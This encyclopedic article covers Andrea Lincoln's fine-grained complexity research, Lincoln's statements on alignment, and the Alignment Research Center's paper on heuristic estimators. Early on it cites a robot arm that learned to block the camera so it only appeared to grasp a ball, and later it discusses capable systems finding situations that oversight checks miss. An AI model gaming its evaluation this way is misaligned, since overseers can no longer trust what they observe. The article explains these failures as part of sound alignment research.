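# Andrea Lincoln and the Alignment Research Center's work on heuristic estimators

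## Andrea Lincoln's research and public views on alignment

Andrea Lincoln, a theoretical computer scientist at Boston University, co-wrote *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) with Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu. The other four worked or had worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people intend. Heuristic estimators are hypothetical algorithms that would estimate a mathematical quantity from arguments that fall short of proof. ARC wants to predict what a neural network will do from its internals, because behaviour that looks good can mislead. In *Heuristic Arguments*, Neyman (2023) describes a robot arm that OpenAI tried to train to grasp a ball, but which learned to put itself in front of the camera so that it only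 appeared to grasp it. Proofs about large networks are mostly out of reach, so ARC studies weaker arguments, of a kind mathematicians already use. For example, proving that a particular stretch of enormous numbers contains between 500 and 2,000 primes may take an impossibly long computation, but the average density of primes at that size gives a confident estimate of about 1,000. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask what rules a heuristic estimator should obey, and propose that it should not be able to predict its own errors.

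The paper lists its five authors alphabetically and gives Lincoln's affiliation as Boston University. ARC dates most of the work to 2023, but no public source describes Lincoln's role in it.

According to *Andrea Lincoln*, a University of Illinois profile from the fifth year of Lincoln's doctorate, Lincoln earned a bachelor's degree at MIT in 2014, with majors in mathematics and in electrical engineering and computer science, and a master of engineering there in 2015 under Erik Demaine. Lincoln then completed a master's at Stanford in 2016 under Virginia Vassilevska Williams and followed her to MIT. According to Boston University, Lincoln received the PhD in 2020, held a postdoctoral fellowship with Barna Saha at Berkeley in 2020–2021, and started the current job in 2023. The publications listed on Lincoln's website include papers on computer caches, string comparison and Tetris with unusual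 pieces, but most are on fine-grained complexity. Lincoln describes the aim of that work as building "networks of reductions that give shared explanations for the hardness of problems".

### Reductions and conditional hardness

Fine-grained complexity studies the exponents in algorithms' running times. For example, the 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps, and for decades nobody could get the exponent below 2. For all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), the problem of finding the distance between every two points in a network, nobody could get it below 3. Nobody could prove that lower exponents were impossible either, so researchers adopted the impossibility as a hypothesis and worked out what else would follow from it.

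The tool for this is the reduction, a method for solving one problem with a solver for another. For example, 3SUM asks whether some $a$ from one list and some $b$ from a second add up to some $c$ from a third. A reduction can turn this into a geometry problem by placing points on three evenly spaced horizontal lines, at $2a$ on the bottom line for every $a$, at $c$ on the middle line for every $c$, and at $2b$ on the top line for every $b$. The straight line from $2a$ to $2b$ crosses the middle line at $a+b$, so it passes through the point at $c$ exactly when $a+b=c$. A fast program for finding such line-ups would therefore give a fast program for 3SUM, so if 3SUM has no fast program, neither does the geometry problem. This is called conditional hardness, a lower bound that holds if the hypothesis is true.

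*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives the general definition of a fine-grained reduction. Let $a(n)$ and $b(n)$ be the times that the standard methods need for two problems, A and B. Then A reduces to B in the fine-grained sense if any method that solves B in $O(b(n)^{1-\varepsilon})$ steps, for some positive constant $\varepsilon$, yields a method that solves A in $O(a(n)^{1-\delta})$ steps, for some positive constant $\delta$. The two running times need not match. In a 2020 paper, Lincoln, Adam Polak and Vassilevska Williams studied MonoConvolution: given three integer sequences $a$, $b$ and $c$ of length $n$, decide for every index $i$ whether some $j<i$ has $a[j]=b[i-j]=c[i]$. The best known method took about $n^{1.5}$ steps. They proved that a method that beats $n^{1.5}$ for MonoConvolution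 would yield one that beats $n^2$ for 3SUM, and vice versa.

### Hardness on average

All of this concerns the worst case. A problem can be hard on a few inputs and easy on nearly all others, which makes it useless for cryptography, where a user generates an instance at random and needs it to be hard. In 2019 Rio LaVigne, Lincoln and Vassilevska Williams published a public-key encryption scheme built on zero-$k$-clique, a problem they assumed to be hard on average. The task is to find $k$ points in a network with integer-weighted links, all linked to each other, whose link weights sum to zero. Trying every group of $k$ points takes about $n^k$ steps. Fine-grained cryptography of this kind gives weaker security than ordinary cryptography. If breaking a scheme takes time $t$, the honest parties need about $t^c$ for some $c$ well below 1, so the attacker's disadvantage is only polynomial, far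 smaller than ordinary encryption aims for.

The weak point was the assumption, since assuming that a problem is hard on average is stronger than assuming it is hard in the worst case. In *New Techniques for Proving Fine-Grained Average-Case Hardness*, Dalirrooyfard, Lincoln and Vassilevska Williams (2020) looked for ways to derive average-case hardness from worst-case hardness. This does not work for Orthogonal Vectors, the standard problem of deciding whether, among $n$ strings of zeros and ones, there are two that never have a 1 in the same position. Daniel Kane and Ryan Williams had already found a method that takes less than $n^2$ time on random strings, and Dalirrooyfard and colleagues found that even counting all such pairs is fast on random strings.

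So Dalirrooyfard and colleagues changed the problem. In their "factored" version, each input item is a short row of sets and represents every string formed by picking one piece from each set. For example, the sets {001, 010} and {010, 110} represent four strings: 001010, 001110, 010010 and 010110. The number of matching pairs between two items is the product of the numbers of matches between their corresponding sets. The total over all items is a polynomial in the input, and the values of a suitable polynomial at random-looking points determine its value at any point. An algorithm that counts quickly on random factored inputs, with a small enough failure rate, could therefore be used to count quickly on the worst ones. They then extended average-case hardness to familiar tasks such as counting the matches of a regular expression, though on specially constructed distributions of inputs.

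They had only a partial result for the encryption scheme. The scheme requires that *detecting* a zero-$k$-clique be hard, but the worst-case-to-average-case techniques work for *counting*. They showed that a sufficiently reliable detector on random inputs would yield a counter, but the required reliability was too high for this to establish the hardness the scheme needs.

Christiano and colleagues use a coarser notion of hardness, which comes up again with their test cases. Deciding whether a logical formula has any satisfying assignment is the classic hard problem. Counting all its satisfying assignments is at least as hard, because the count also shows whether there are any. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give a polynomial-time algorithm for that count. The reasoning is the same as for the three horizontal lines, but the question is now whether a fast algorithm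 exists at all, regardless of the exact exponent. Christiano and colleagues prove that computing one natural kind of estimate is #P-hard, so it is infeasible in practice if counting solutions is as hard as nearly everyone believes.

### The refutations of October 2026

In October 2026 Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both the 3SUM and the APSP hypotheses, with algorithms that run in $O(n^{1.9992})$ and $O(n^{2.9995})$ time. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the core algorithm while working on a problem from Lincoln's research. An Anthropic employee had set an internal model to work on open problems in cryptography, one of which concerned constructions that, like the 2019 scheme, rely on zero-$k$-clique being hard on average. Asked to verify and improve the constructions, Claude instead found a faster algorithm for zero-$k$-clique, first for random inputs and then for all inputs.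 It adapted Don Coppersmith's 1982 method for multiplying matrices so that it does only the work needed for the entries someone wants, and known reductions turn 3SUM and APSP into a task of that form. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and extended the result.

The same month, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) disproved a third hypothesis, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This is the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard form of the satisfiability problem, takes time exponential in the number of variables. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which Lincoln could assume in 2020 papers on hardness, implies the weaker hypothesis and is therefore also false.

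What this does to Lincoln's results depends on which way each reduction runs.

The encryption scheme's original hardness assumption is false, because zero-$k$-clique now has an algorithm whose exponent is below $k$ (2.9983 for $k=3$), and an algorithm that works on every input also works on random ones. The saving is tiny, so an attacker may well still have to do more work than the honest parties, but proving that would require a new, weaker assumption. One theorem in the 2020 paper with Dalirrooyfard derives the hardness of a factored triangle problem from any one of SETH, the APSP hypothesis and the 3SUM hypothesis. The theorem is still correct, but it no longer gives any reason to think the problem is hard, since all three hypotheses are false. The results that start from the hardness of Orthogonal Vectors are still supported, because although SETH implies that Orthogonal Vectors is hard,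 it could be hard even with SETH false.

Other reductions have become more useful. A reduction from A to B, originally proved to show that B is hard, also turns a fast algorithm for B into one for A. Through the equivalence that Lincoln, Polak and Vassilevska Williams proved, the new 3SUM algorithm reduces the running time for MonoConvolution from $n^{1.5}$ to $n^{1.4999}$. Similarly, a 2018 paper by Lincoln, Vassilevska Williams and Ryan Williams yields the first algorithm with an exponent below 3 for the Wiener index of a network, which is the sum of all its distances. A reduction that runs only from 3SUM to another problem gives no such speedup. For instance, finding three points on a line in the plane is no faster than before, but the presumed hardness of 3SUM is no longer a reason to think a faster algorithm is impossible.

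Bill Gasarch's post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, includes notes from two years earlier that list the grounds for believing the hypotheses: many people had tried and failed to refute them, and they seemed right. The hypotheses had no equivalent of the theorem that ties every problem in NP to satisfiability. Gasarch now suggests falling back on the weaker conjecture that 3SUM cannot be solved in less than $n^{1.5}$ time, "at least until" an AI does so. The #P-hardness result in the 2024 paper is much better supported. Anthropic's algorithm counts the solutions of a 3-SAT formula, but its running time is still far from polynomial.

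### Statements on alignment

Lincoln has said very little in public about alignment. The main statement is a three-sentence endorsement on the website of The Alignment Project, a research fund led by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In it, Lincoln calls the alignment problem fundamental, believes that solutions "are necessary for human flourishing", and holds that approaches aiming at provable guarantees suit circumstances where a solution must be "robust to optimization pressure". The same sentences appear on the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Lincoln* page as the answer to why Lincoln cares about existential safety, along with one expressing interest in approaches that would yield provable guarantees.

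Shafi Goldwasser, another adviser to the fund, uses an almost identical clause about provable guarantees in an endorsement on the same website, so some of the wording may come from a shared draft. But Goldwasser's reason is that AI is an attractive target for attackers, while Lincoln's is optimization pressure.

Lincoln does not define the phrase, which usually means that something is searching hard for whatever scores well. Such a search tends to find the weaknesses in a test. Suppose an overseer checks a model in ten thousand sampled situations and sees no failure. That is good evidence about similar situations, but poor evidence about one that a capable system has picked because the check misses it. A proof that covers every input leaves no such gap. This is the difference between average-case and worst-case guarantees, so the argument would probably appeal to someone with Lincoln's training,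 although the endorsement does not draw the comparison.

A guarantee depends on its assumptions, and the 2019 encryption scheme is now an example. Its security argument assumed that zero-$k$-clique is hard, and an AI model that had been asked to improve such schemes broke that assumption instead. A guarantee without unproved hypotheses would avoid this problem, but someone would still have to define aligned behaviour formally.

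When the UK government launched the fund on 30 July 2025, it named Lincoln to the expert advisory board (*AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The board also includes Yoshua Bengio, Zico Kolter and Buck Shlegeris. The fund offers grants of up to £1 million, cloud computing credits from Amazon and a route to venture capital. Its first round drew more than 800 applications and made 60 awards, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, and total funding has reached £27 million. The funded projects cover much more than provable guarantees. One applies the economics of incentives to AI systems, and another, at Stanford, is testing a training method whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution. The advisers guide the fund's direction, but expert reviewers and a moderation board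 assessed the full proposals, so the grants are not evidence of Lincoln's own opinions.

Lincoln has also done some hands-on work with a language model, on a web tool called the Residual Stream Viewer. Adam Yedidia, Lincoln's co-author on a 2020 paper about random satisfiability problems, announced it in *New tool: the residual stream viewer*. At every layer, the small version of GPT-2 holds a vector of 768 numbers for each word or part of a word. The user picks a direction in the space of these vectors, and the tool colours each word blue or red according to how far its vector points that way. One direction seems to have auxiliary verbs such as "is" and "should" at one end and proper nouns at the other. Yedidia warned that even when a direction matches a recognisable feature, the network may not be using it.

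## The rule that an estimator should not predict its own errors

A heuristic estimator $G$ takes a mathematical expression $Y$ and a set of arguments $\Pi$ and returns a numerical estimate of $Y$, written $G(Y \mid \Pi)$. Christiano and colleagues illustrate it with an example in which $Y$ is the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \ldots, \sqrt{120}$. Someone who has not worked out any of these digits has no reason to favour one value over another, so the best guess for each is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, and the best guess for $Y$ is $20 \times 4.5 = 90$. A short calculation then shows that $\sqrt{101}$ lies between 10.049875 and 10.049876, so its sixth digit is 5 and the estimate becomes $5 + 19 \times 4.5 = 90.5$. The same calculation for $\sqrt{102}$ gives a 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. After all twenty calculations, the estimate is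 the exact sum, 78.

An argument can also narrow a digit to a few possibilities. A rougher calculation might put $\sqrt{101}$ between 10.049875 and 10.049879, which leaves 5, 6, 7 and 8 as possible sixth digits. Their average is 6.5, so the estimate of $Y$ would be 92.

The closest existing thing to a heuristic estimator is a proof verifier, a program that takes a mathematical statement and a purported proof and checks whether the proof is valid. Like a verifier, $G$ only uses the arguments it is given, so it may return something other than 4 for $2 \cdot 2$ if none of them works out the product. But $G$ always returns a number, while a verifier can't reach a conclusion until it receives a valid proof or disproof. One valid proof settles a question for good, whereas a further argument can always overturn an estimate. $G$ therefore has to combine what all its arguments suggest, which is the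 hard part.

### What an estimator should satisfy

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, introduced heuristic estimators and listed the properties they wanted one to have. The presumption of independence is the default of estimating the average of $XY$ as the average of $X$ times the average of $Y$ when there is no information about how $X$ and $Y$ are related. Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. Treating "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" as independent gives a probability of about $1/\ln^2 N$ that both are prime, which implies about $N/\ln^2 N$ twin primes up to $N$.

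Further arguments can then correct the default. If $x$ is an odd prime, $x+2$ is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3, 5 and so on lowers that chance, and all the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. The same default predicts just as many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but one number in each such pair is even, so the correction reduces that estimate to essentially zero.

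Two of their other requirements have exact statements and matter for everything that follows. Linearity means that for any numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$G(aX + bY \mid \Pi) = a\,G(X \mid \Pi) + b\,G(Y \mid \Pi).$$

Respect for proofs means that anyone with a proof that $Y \ge 0$ can turn it into an argument that keeps $G$'s estimate of $Y$ from being negative, whatever other arguments $G$ receives. The researchers also wanted $G$ to return the right value for a constant, to ignore the order and repetition of arguments, and to keep its estimate unchanged when a new argument is irrelevant. They stated this last requirement and the presumption of independence only informally. They knew of no estimator that meets all six requirements.

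An estimator can easily fail them. Suppose an estimator returns the midpoint between the best lower and upper bounds that follow from its arguments. Let $A$ and $B$ each be 0 or 1, defined in such a complicated way that nobody can prove anything else about them. The only provable bounds on $AB$ are 0 and 1, so the estimate is ½, as it is for $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$. Exactly one of these four products equals 1, so they add up to 1, but the four estimates add up to 2.

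### Coherence and truth

That objection to the midpoint estimator holds whatever the true values of $A$ and $B$ are, because it concerns whether the estimates are consistent with each other. Christiano, Neyman and Xu put this kind of test first. They write that estimates "need not be calibrated", so statements given a probability of 70% need not be true 70% of the time. They also chose not to require every valid argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth.

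In the square-root example, the true sum is 78, so the correct calculation for $\sqrt{101}$ moves the estimate the wrong way, from 90 to 90.5. That is bad luck, but someone who wanted to mislead could do far worse. Nine of the twenty digits are 5 or more, and presenting the calculations for only those nine would raise the estimate to 109.5, even though every calculation is correct. Christiano, Neyman and Xu show that for some infinite sums the estimate need never settle, because more hand-picked terms can always drive it as high or as low as one likes. Letting two opponents take turns choosing terms does not reliably help. If the positive terms are rarer but larger than the negative ones, each argument for a high value raises the estimate more than each argument for a low value lowers it, and the estimate can grow to infinity although the true sum is finite.

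Still, they did not think coherence was sufficient. They proposed testing a candidate estimator on cases like the twin primes, where people already accept an informal argument. The estimator should reproduce the accepted estimate and stay close to it even when also given misleading arguments. Since anyone could write a finite list of answers into the algorithm, they planned to keep a private set of test cases. Even in these tests, the standard is the estimate that a good argument supports. Nobody can count the twin primes below $2^{256}$ to check that estimate.

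In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published an algorithm for logical induction, which assigns a probability to every logical statement. Each day it receives a proof of some fact, and it gives more weight to the prediction methods that have done well so far. It would eventually rely on arguments like the one about twin primes if they kept leading to good predictions. But unlike the estimator Christiano, Neyman and Xu want, it would not revise its probability for the twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many pairs of twin primes, just because someone presented the argument.

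### Why linearity and respect for proofs are not enough

In the doctoral thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) worked on the problem for Boolean circuits, which compute a single 0 or 1 from a string of input bits. The goal is to estimate the fraction of inputs on which a circuit outputs 1. Linearity here means that the estimate for a circuit must be the average of the estimates for two smaller circuits, one with a chosen input bit fixed at 0 and one with it fixed at 1.

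Neyman found an efficient algorithm that satisfies both linearity and respect for proofs. It collects every linear inequality that the arguments prove, such as "this circuit outputs 1 at most half the time", and adds the equations that must hold between versions of the same circuit with different bits fixed. It then uses linear programming, a standard method for solving many linear constraints at once, to find numbers that satisfy all of them, and builds its estimates from those numbers.

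Many sets of numbers usually satisfy the constraints, and the algorithm takes whichever one it happens to find. Taking the centre of the whole region of solutions would be less arbitrary, so Neyman tried that too. Suppose there is no information about three circuits except that each outputs 1 between 0% and 100% of the time. The centre puts each of them at ½, which seems right. Now add a fourth circuit that outputs 1 exactly when all three do. Its fraction cannot be higher than any of theirs, or lower than the sum of theirs minus 2. This is true of any three circuits, so it carries no information about these three, yet it moves the centre and raises the estimate for each of them from ½ to 14/25. This happens because the fourth fraction has the widest range of possible values when the other three are all ⅔, so the region of solutions is widest above ½. Christiano and colleagues report that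 the linear-programming algorithm has the same fault generally, with arguments that contain no information affecting its estimates.

Adding a requirement to fix this can ask too much of an estimator, even if the requirement looks modest. Neyman proved that no efficient estimator can satisfy linearity and respect for proofs while keeping all its estimates of such fractions between 0 and 1, unless there is an efficient way to count the satisfying assignments of a logical formula.

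The proof uses the estimator to count the assignments that satisfy a formula. It starts with all the formulas made of $k$ clauses, with three variables in each clause, that differ only in which variables have a "not" in front of them. It then constructs one circuit that takes a formula from this family and an assignment to its variables, and outputs 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula. A short proof shows that the circuit outputs 1 on exactly a fraction $(7/8)^k$ of its inputs. For each clause there are also eight short proofs, one for each pattern of "nots", that the circuit outputs 0 whenever the assignment violates that clause. $G$ receives all of these proofs.

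Every input on which the circuit outputs 0 now belongs to a group whose average estimate must be 0. Estimates can't be negative, so each estimate in the group must be 0. On the remaining inputs, the circuit outputs 1 and the estimate is at most 1, so no estimate exceeds the true output. But the average estimate over all inputs must equal the average true output, so every estimate must be correct. By linearity, $G$'s estimate for any formula is then the exact fraction of assignments that satisfy it, which gives the number of satisfying assignments. Finding this number is the #P-hard problem from Lincoln's field, and $G$ would have solved it with only $8k+1$ short arguments.

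### From Bayesian updating to iterated estimation

Christiano and colleagues based their new requirement on how a Bayesian reasoner, someone who holds probabilities and updates them on evidence, treats future evidence. Before working out the sixth digit of $\sqrt{101}$, such a person estimates $Y$ at 90. Afterwards the estimate will be 85.5 plus the digit, which gives ten equally likely values from 85.5 to 94.5, with an average of 90. The person knows the estimate will change, since no digit equals 4.5, but cannot predict in which direction. Anyone who expected new information to raise an estimate by 1 on average would have a reason to raise it by 1 now. Christiano and colleagues call the matching rule for heuristic estimators the principle of unpredictable errors.

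Probability theory has an exact version, the law of iterated expectations. Let $H'$ be the information someone has now, and let $H$ be fuller information that includes it. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid H] \,\big|\, H'\,\big] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid H'].$$

The inner expectation averages $Y$ within each group of cases that share the same fuller information. The outer expectation averages those group averages over all cases compatible with $H'$, weighting each group by its probability. The result equals the average of $Y$ over all those cases.

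Iterated estimation is the same equation with $G$ in place of the expectation and sets of arguments in place of information. For every expression $Y$, and all sets of arguments with $\Pi'$ contained in $\Pi$,

$$G\big(G(Y \mid \Pi) \,\big|\, \Pi'\big) = G(Y \mid \Pi').$$

In the example, let $\Pi'$ contain the calculation for $\sqrt{101}$, and let $\Pi$ contain the calculations for both $\sqrt{101}$ and $\sqrt{102}$. Given only $\Pi'$, $G$ estimates $Y$ at 90.5. It should therefore also give 90.5 as its estimate of $G(Y \mid \Pi)$, even though $G(Y \mid \Pi)$ is 90. When $\Pi' = \Pi$, iterated estimation and linearity together give $G(Y - G(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi) = 0$, so $G$ estimates its own error as zero.

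This is odd because the outer $G$ could read the calculation for $\sqrt{102}$. That calculation is part of $\Pi$, and the outer $G$ receives the whole expression $G(Y \mid \Pi)$ as its input. A Bayesian reasoner cannot predict the update because the evidence has not arrived. Neyman, who gave an informal version of iterated estimation in the thesis, saw that the outer $G$ has to be "blinded" to those extra arguments and counted this as a reason for doubt. Neyman's answer is that an estimator should behave this way anyway. It should use the arguments in its second slot and draw no conclusions about the expression in its first slot beyond what those arguments support, as an estimator already does when it returns something other than 4 for $2 \cdot 2$.

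### Error orthogonality

An estimator can have an expected error of zero and still make errors that it could have avoided. Suppose its estimates of $Y$ are right on average, but tend to be too low whenever its estimate of some other quantity $X$ is high. Adding a suitable multiple of the estimate of $X$ would then improve the estimate of $Y$. Error orthogonality rules this out. For all expressions $X$ and $Y$, and all sets of arguments with $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ contained in $\Pi$,

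$$G\Big(\big(Y - G(Y \mid \Pi)\big)\cdot G(X \mid \Pi_1) \,\Big|\, \Pi_2\Big) = 0.$$

The first factor is the error in the estimate of $Y$, and the second is the estimate of $X$. $\Pi_2$ contains the arguments available for judging whether the two are correlated. This rule also has a counterpart in probability theory, where the error left after someone uses all their information is uncorrelated with anything they can compute from it.

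Let $X$ be the sixth digit of $\sqrt{101}$, let $\Pi$ and $\Pi_1$ both contain the calculation of that digit, and let $\Pi_2$ be empty. The outer $G$ then has no calculation to use, so any digit $d$ is possible. For each $d$, the estimate of $Y$ based on $\Pi$ is $d + 85.5$, which is also the best guess for $Y$ given $d$. The expected error is therefore zero for each possible digit, so the expected product is zero as well.

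The rule applies only when the conditions on the sets hold. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which $\Pi$ and $\Pi_1$ are empty and $\Pi_2$ contains the calculation for $\sqrt{101}$, so $\Pi_2$ is not contained in $\Pi$. The outer $G$ now estimates $Y$ at 90.5, while the estimate under examination is 90, so the expected error is 0.5. With no arguments, the estimate of $X$ is 4.5, so the product is $0.5 \times 4.5 = 2.25$ instead of 0. This answer is reasonable because the outer $G$ has a calculation that was not available for the estimate of 90, and errors are often predictable in hindsight.

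The condition on $\Pi_1$ is just as necessary. If only $\Pi_1$ contains the calculation, the estimate of $Y$ is 90 whatever the digit is, while the estimate of $X$ is the digit itself. A high digit then means 90 is probably too low. Christiano and colleagues note that the expected product is positive. With ten equally likely digits, it is 8.25, the variance of a random digit.

Strictly speaking, error orthogonality is not a generalisation of iterated estimation, though it looks like one because setting $X = 1$ should make the second factor disappear. $G(1 \mid \Pi_1)$ equals 1, but the other requirements do not guarantee that $G$ will evaluate it as 1 when it appears inside a larger product.

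### Two difficulties

Both properties concern $G$'s estimates of its own output, which leads to trouble.

An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation by returning $G(Y \mid \Pi')$ whenever its input has the form $G(Y \mid \Pi)$ and its arguments $\Pi'$ are contained in $\Pi$. The property would then hold even if its estimates of ordinary quantities were poor. Christiano and colleagues reply that $G$ should not treat such inputs as a special case, and that the property should follow from how it handles expressions in general.

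They compare this with a proof verifier $V$. If $V$ is sound, then for any statement $x$ and purported proof $\pi$, the claim "if $V$ accepts $\pi$ as a proof of $x$, then $x$ is true" is provable. If $V$ accepts $\pi$, then $\pi$ itself proves $x$, and if $V$ rejects $\pi$, a record of the run shows that the condition fails. One could therefore program $V$ to approve every claim of this form without checking its proof, but a good verifier would check each proof in the ordinary way. The comparison makes the intention clear, but "general behaviour" is not a formal condition, so it does not exclude the trick.

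The other requirements might rule out this trick. Linearity makes it harder, because $G$ would have to use the substituted value in every sum that includes $G(Y \mid \Pi)$. Respect for proofs could be a bigger obstacle. If $\Pi'$ contained a proof that $G(Y \mid \Pi)$ is below some bound, the substituted value would have to be below it too, and the trick doesn't ensure this. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether the two properties narrow down the estimators that satisfy linearity and respect for proofs, or whether any such estimator can be trivially modified to satisfy the two properties as well.

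The properties also give little help in designing $G$. A useful requirement would specify what $G$ should return for simple expressions. But even the simplest equation that follows from either property involves estimating an expression that contains $G$'s own code, so it is hard to apply before one has an algorithm. Neyman's thesis suggests another rule borrowed from conditional expectations. Under this rule, $G$ may treat its estimates based on arguments it already has as known constants when they multiply something else. Christiano and colleagues expect this rule to have the same problems.

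An estimator can satisfy iterated estimation even when its estimates are predictably too low. Suppose $G$ counts every digit it has no calculation for as 0, so its estimates of $Y$ start at 0, go to 5 and then 9, and end at 78. If $G$ also counts the missing digits as 0 when it predicts its own later estimates, it satisfies iterated estimation at every step. Its estimates almost always go up, which anyone who knows how digits behave could have predicted, but $G$ never predicts it. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update*, a summary that accompanied the paper, describes iterated estimation and error orthogonality as mainly "soundness" conditions, which make estimates consistent with one another. Catching this kind of error requires a standard outside $G$, so Christiano and colleagues also tried accuracy, which replaces the outer $G$ with an average over a chosen distribution of expressions.

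## Two tests of accuracy: products of random variables and matrix permanents

If an estimator counts every unknown digit as 0, comparing its estimates with the true values of many similar sums would quickly reveal the error. The accuracy condition formalizes this check.

Let $D$ be a probability distribution over expressions $Y$, let $f(Y)$ be an estimate of $Y$, and let the predictor $X$ be some easily computed quantity that varies with $Y$. Christiano and colleagues call $f$ $X$-accurate over $D$ if

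$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim D}\big[(Y - f(Y))\,X\big] = 0.$$

Accuracy with respect to $X = 1$ means that the errors average to zero. For other predictors, it means that the size of $X$ does not indicate, on average, whether the estimate is too high or too low. An estimator is self-accurate if it is accurate with respect to itself, and multiaccurate if it is accurate with respect to every predictor in some set.

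This differs from accuracy in the everyday sense. Suppose $Y = 2c_1 + 3c_2$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimate $3c_2$ is 1-accurate and self-accurate, although it misses by $2c_1$. It is inaccurate only with respect to $c_1$, and adding $2c_1$ makes it perfect. The estimate $2c_1 + 3c_2 + 0.01$ is always off by exactly 0.01, but it is not 1-accurate.

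An estimator is $X$-accurate exactly when adding a multiple of $X$ to it cannot reduce its average squared error. Linear regression picks the weighted sum of the predictors with the smallest average squared error, so the resulting estimator is accurate with respect to every predictor. It is also self-accurate, because it is a weighted sum of the predictors. No other weighted sum is accurate with respect to all of them.

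To apply the definition to $G$, Christiano and colleagues treat an argument as a program that $G$ runs on $Y$. $G$ is $X$-accurate if some short argument makes it $X$-accurate and it stays so whatever other arguments it receives. If one argument does this for $X_1$ and another for $X_2$, then $G$ must merge them into a single estimate that is accurate with respect to both $X_1$ and $X_2$. Regression would do this, provided someone can compute the weights. The Alignment Research Center also calls accuracy a "completeness" condition because it tests whether $G$ can use the information it has.

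### Products of normal variables

The first test case is the average product of $n$ jointly normal variables with mean zero, given their covariances, which measure how strongly each two of them vary together. Writing $\Sigma_{ij}$ for the covariance of $Z_i$ and $Z_j$, a theorem from 1918 gives, for four variables,

$$\mathbb{E}[Z_1Z_2Z_3Z_4] = \Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{34} + \Sigma_{13}\Sigma_{24} + \Sigma_{14}\Sigma_{23}.$$

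For any even $n$, the sum has one term for each way of splitting the variables into pairs, and it is called the hafnian of the covariance matrix. With 20 variables it already has 654,729,075 terms. Some methods are faster than adding up every term, but even the improved algorithm in Li's *Counting Perfect Matchings and Hamiltonian Cycles Faster* takes almost $2^{n/2}$ steps. Christiano and colleagues chose the problem because it is simple to state and isolates the hard part of estimating the average output of a circuit that adds and multiplies. The hard part is the multiplication, since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

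The predictors are partial sums of the hafnian. Some partial sums are easy to compute even though they cover exponentially many pairings. One example comes from dividing the variables into groups of four and allowing only pairs within a group. Each group can be paired in three ways, so it contributes a sum of three terms, and multiplying these $n/4$ sums gives the total over all $3^{n/4}$ such pairings.

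For $D$, every covariance is drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. The products for two different pairings are then uncorrelated, because at least one covariance appears in only one of them. Each product has an average square of 1, so the average of $X_1X_2$ for two predictors is the number of pairings they share.

With four variables, let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ be the three products, so that $Y = p_1 + p_2 + p_3$, and take the predictors $X_1 = p_1 + p_2$ and $X_2 = p_2 + p_3$. Adding the predictors would count $p_2$ twice. If regression gives them weights $a$ and $b$, the accuracy conditions are

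$$2a + b = 2, \qquad a + 2b = 2,$$

so both weights are ⅔. The merged estimate is $\tfrac{2}{3}p_1 + \tfrac{4}{3}p_2 + \tfrac{2}{3}p_3$, with an average squared error of ⅓, against 1 for either predictor alone or for their plain sum. The 2s in the equations are the numbers of pairings in each predictor, and the coefficient 1 is the number they share. If they shared none, both weights would be 1. For two predictors with $s$ pairings each, $k$ of them shared, both weights are $s/(s+k)$.

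### Why the exact merge is hard

Finding the weights requires counting the shared pairings, which Christiano and colleagues prove is #P-hard. They start from a 3-SAT formula, with three variables in each clause. An assignment satisfies the formula if it makes at least one part of every clause true. For each occurrence of a variable, they introduce four items, which can be paired in three ways. They use one of these ways to represent "true" and another to represent "false".

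The first predictor contains the pairings in which every variable has the same value wherever it occurs, so there is one pairing for each assignment. The second contains the pairings in which each clause has one of the seven combinations of values that satisfy it, even if a variable is true in one clause and false in another. A pairing that belongs to both is an assignment that satisfies every clause, so the number of shared pairings is the number of satisfying assignments.

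For the formula "($x$ or $y$ or $z$) and (not $x$ or $y$ or $z$)", the first predictor has 8 pairings, the second has $7 \times 7 = 49$, and they share the 6 that correspond to satisfying assignments. The regression weights are about 0.28 and 0.97, and one could calculate the 6 from the exact weights. For a long formula, both predictors are still easy to compute on any given matrix, but nobody knows an efficient way to count the pairings they share.

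This rules out an efficient exact merge only for weighted sums, and only if #P-hard problems have no efficient algorithms. An estimator of some other form might still be accurate. For example, the hafnian itself has no error, so it is accurate with respect to every predictor, but it takes too long to compute. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can turn every pair of such predictors into an efficient estimator that is 1-accurate, self-accurate and accurate with respect to both. They also extend this to a stronger conjecture about $G$, whose arguments could include hints about merging. They doubt that hints would help, since $G$ would seem to need one for every pair of predictors.

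Both conjectures appear to be open as of December 2026. The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 do not settle them, since they do not run in polynomial time. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm OpenAI published amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, so it has no practical effect on the counting problem.

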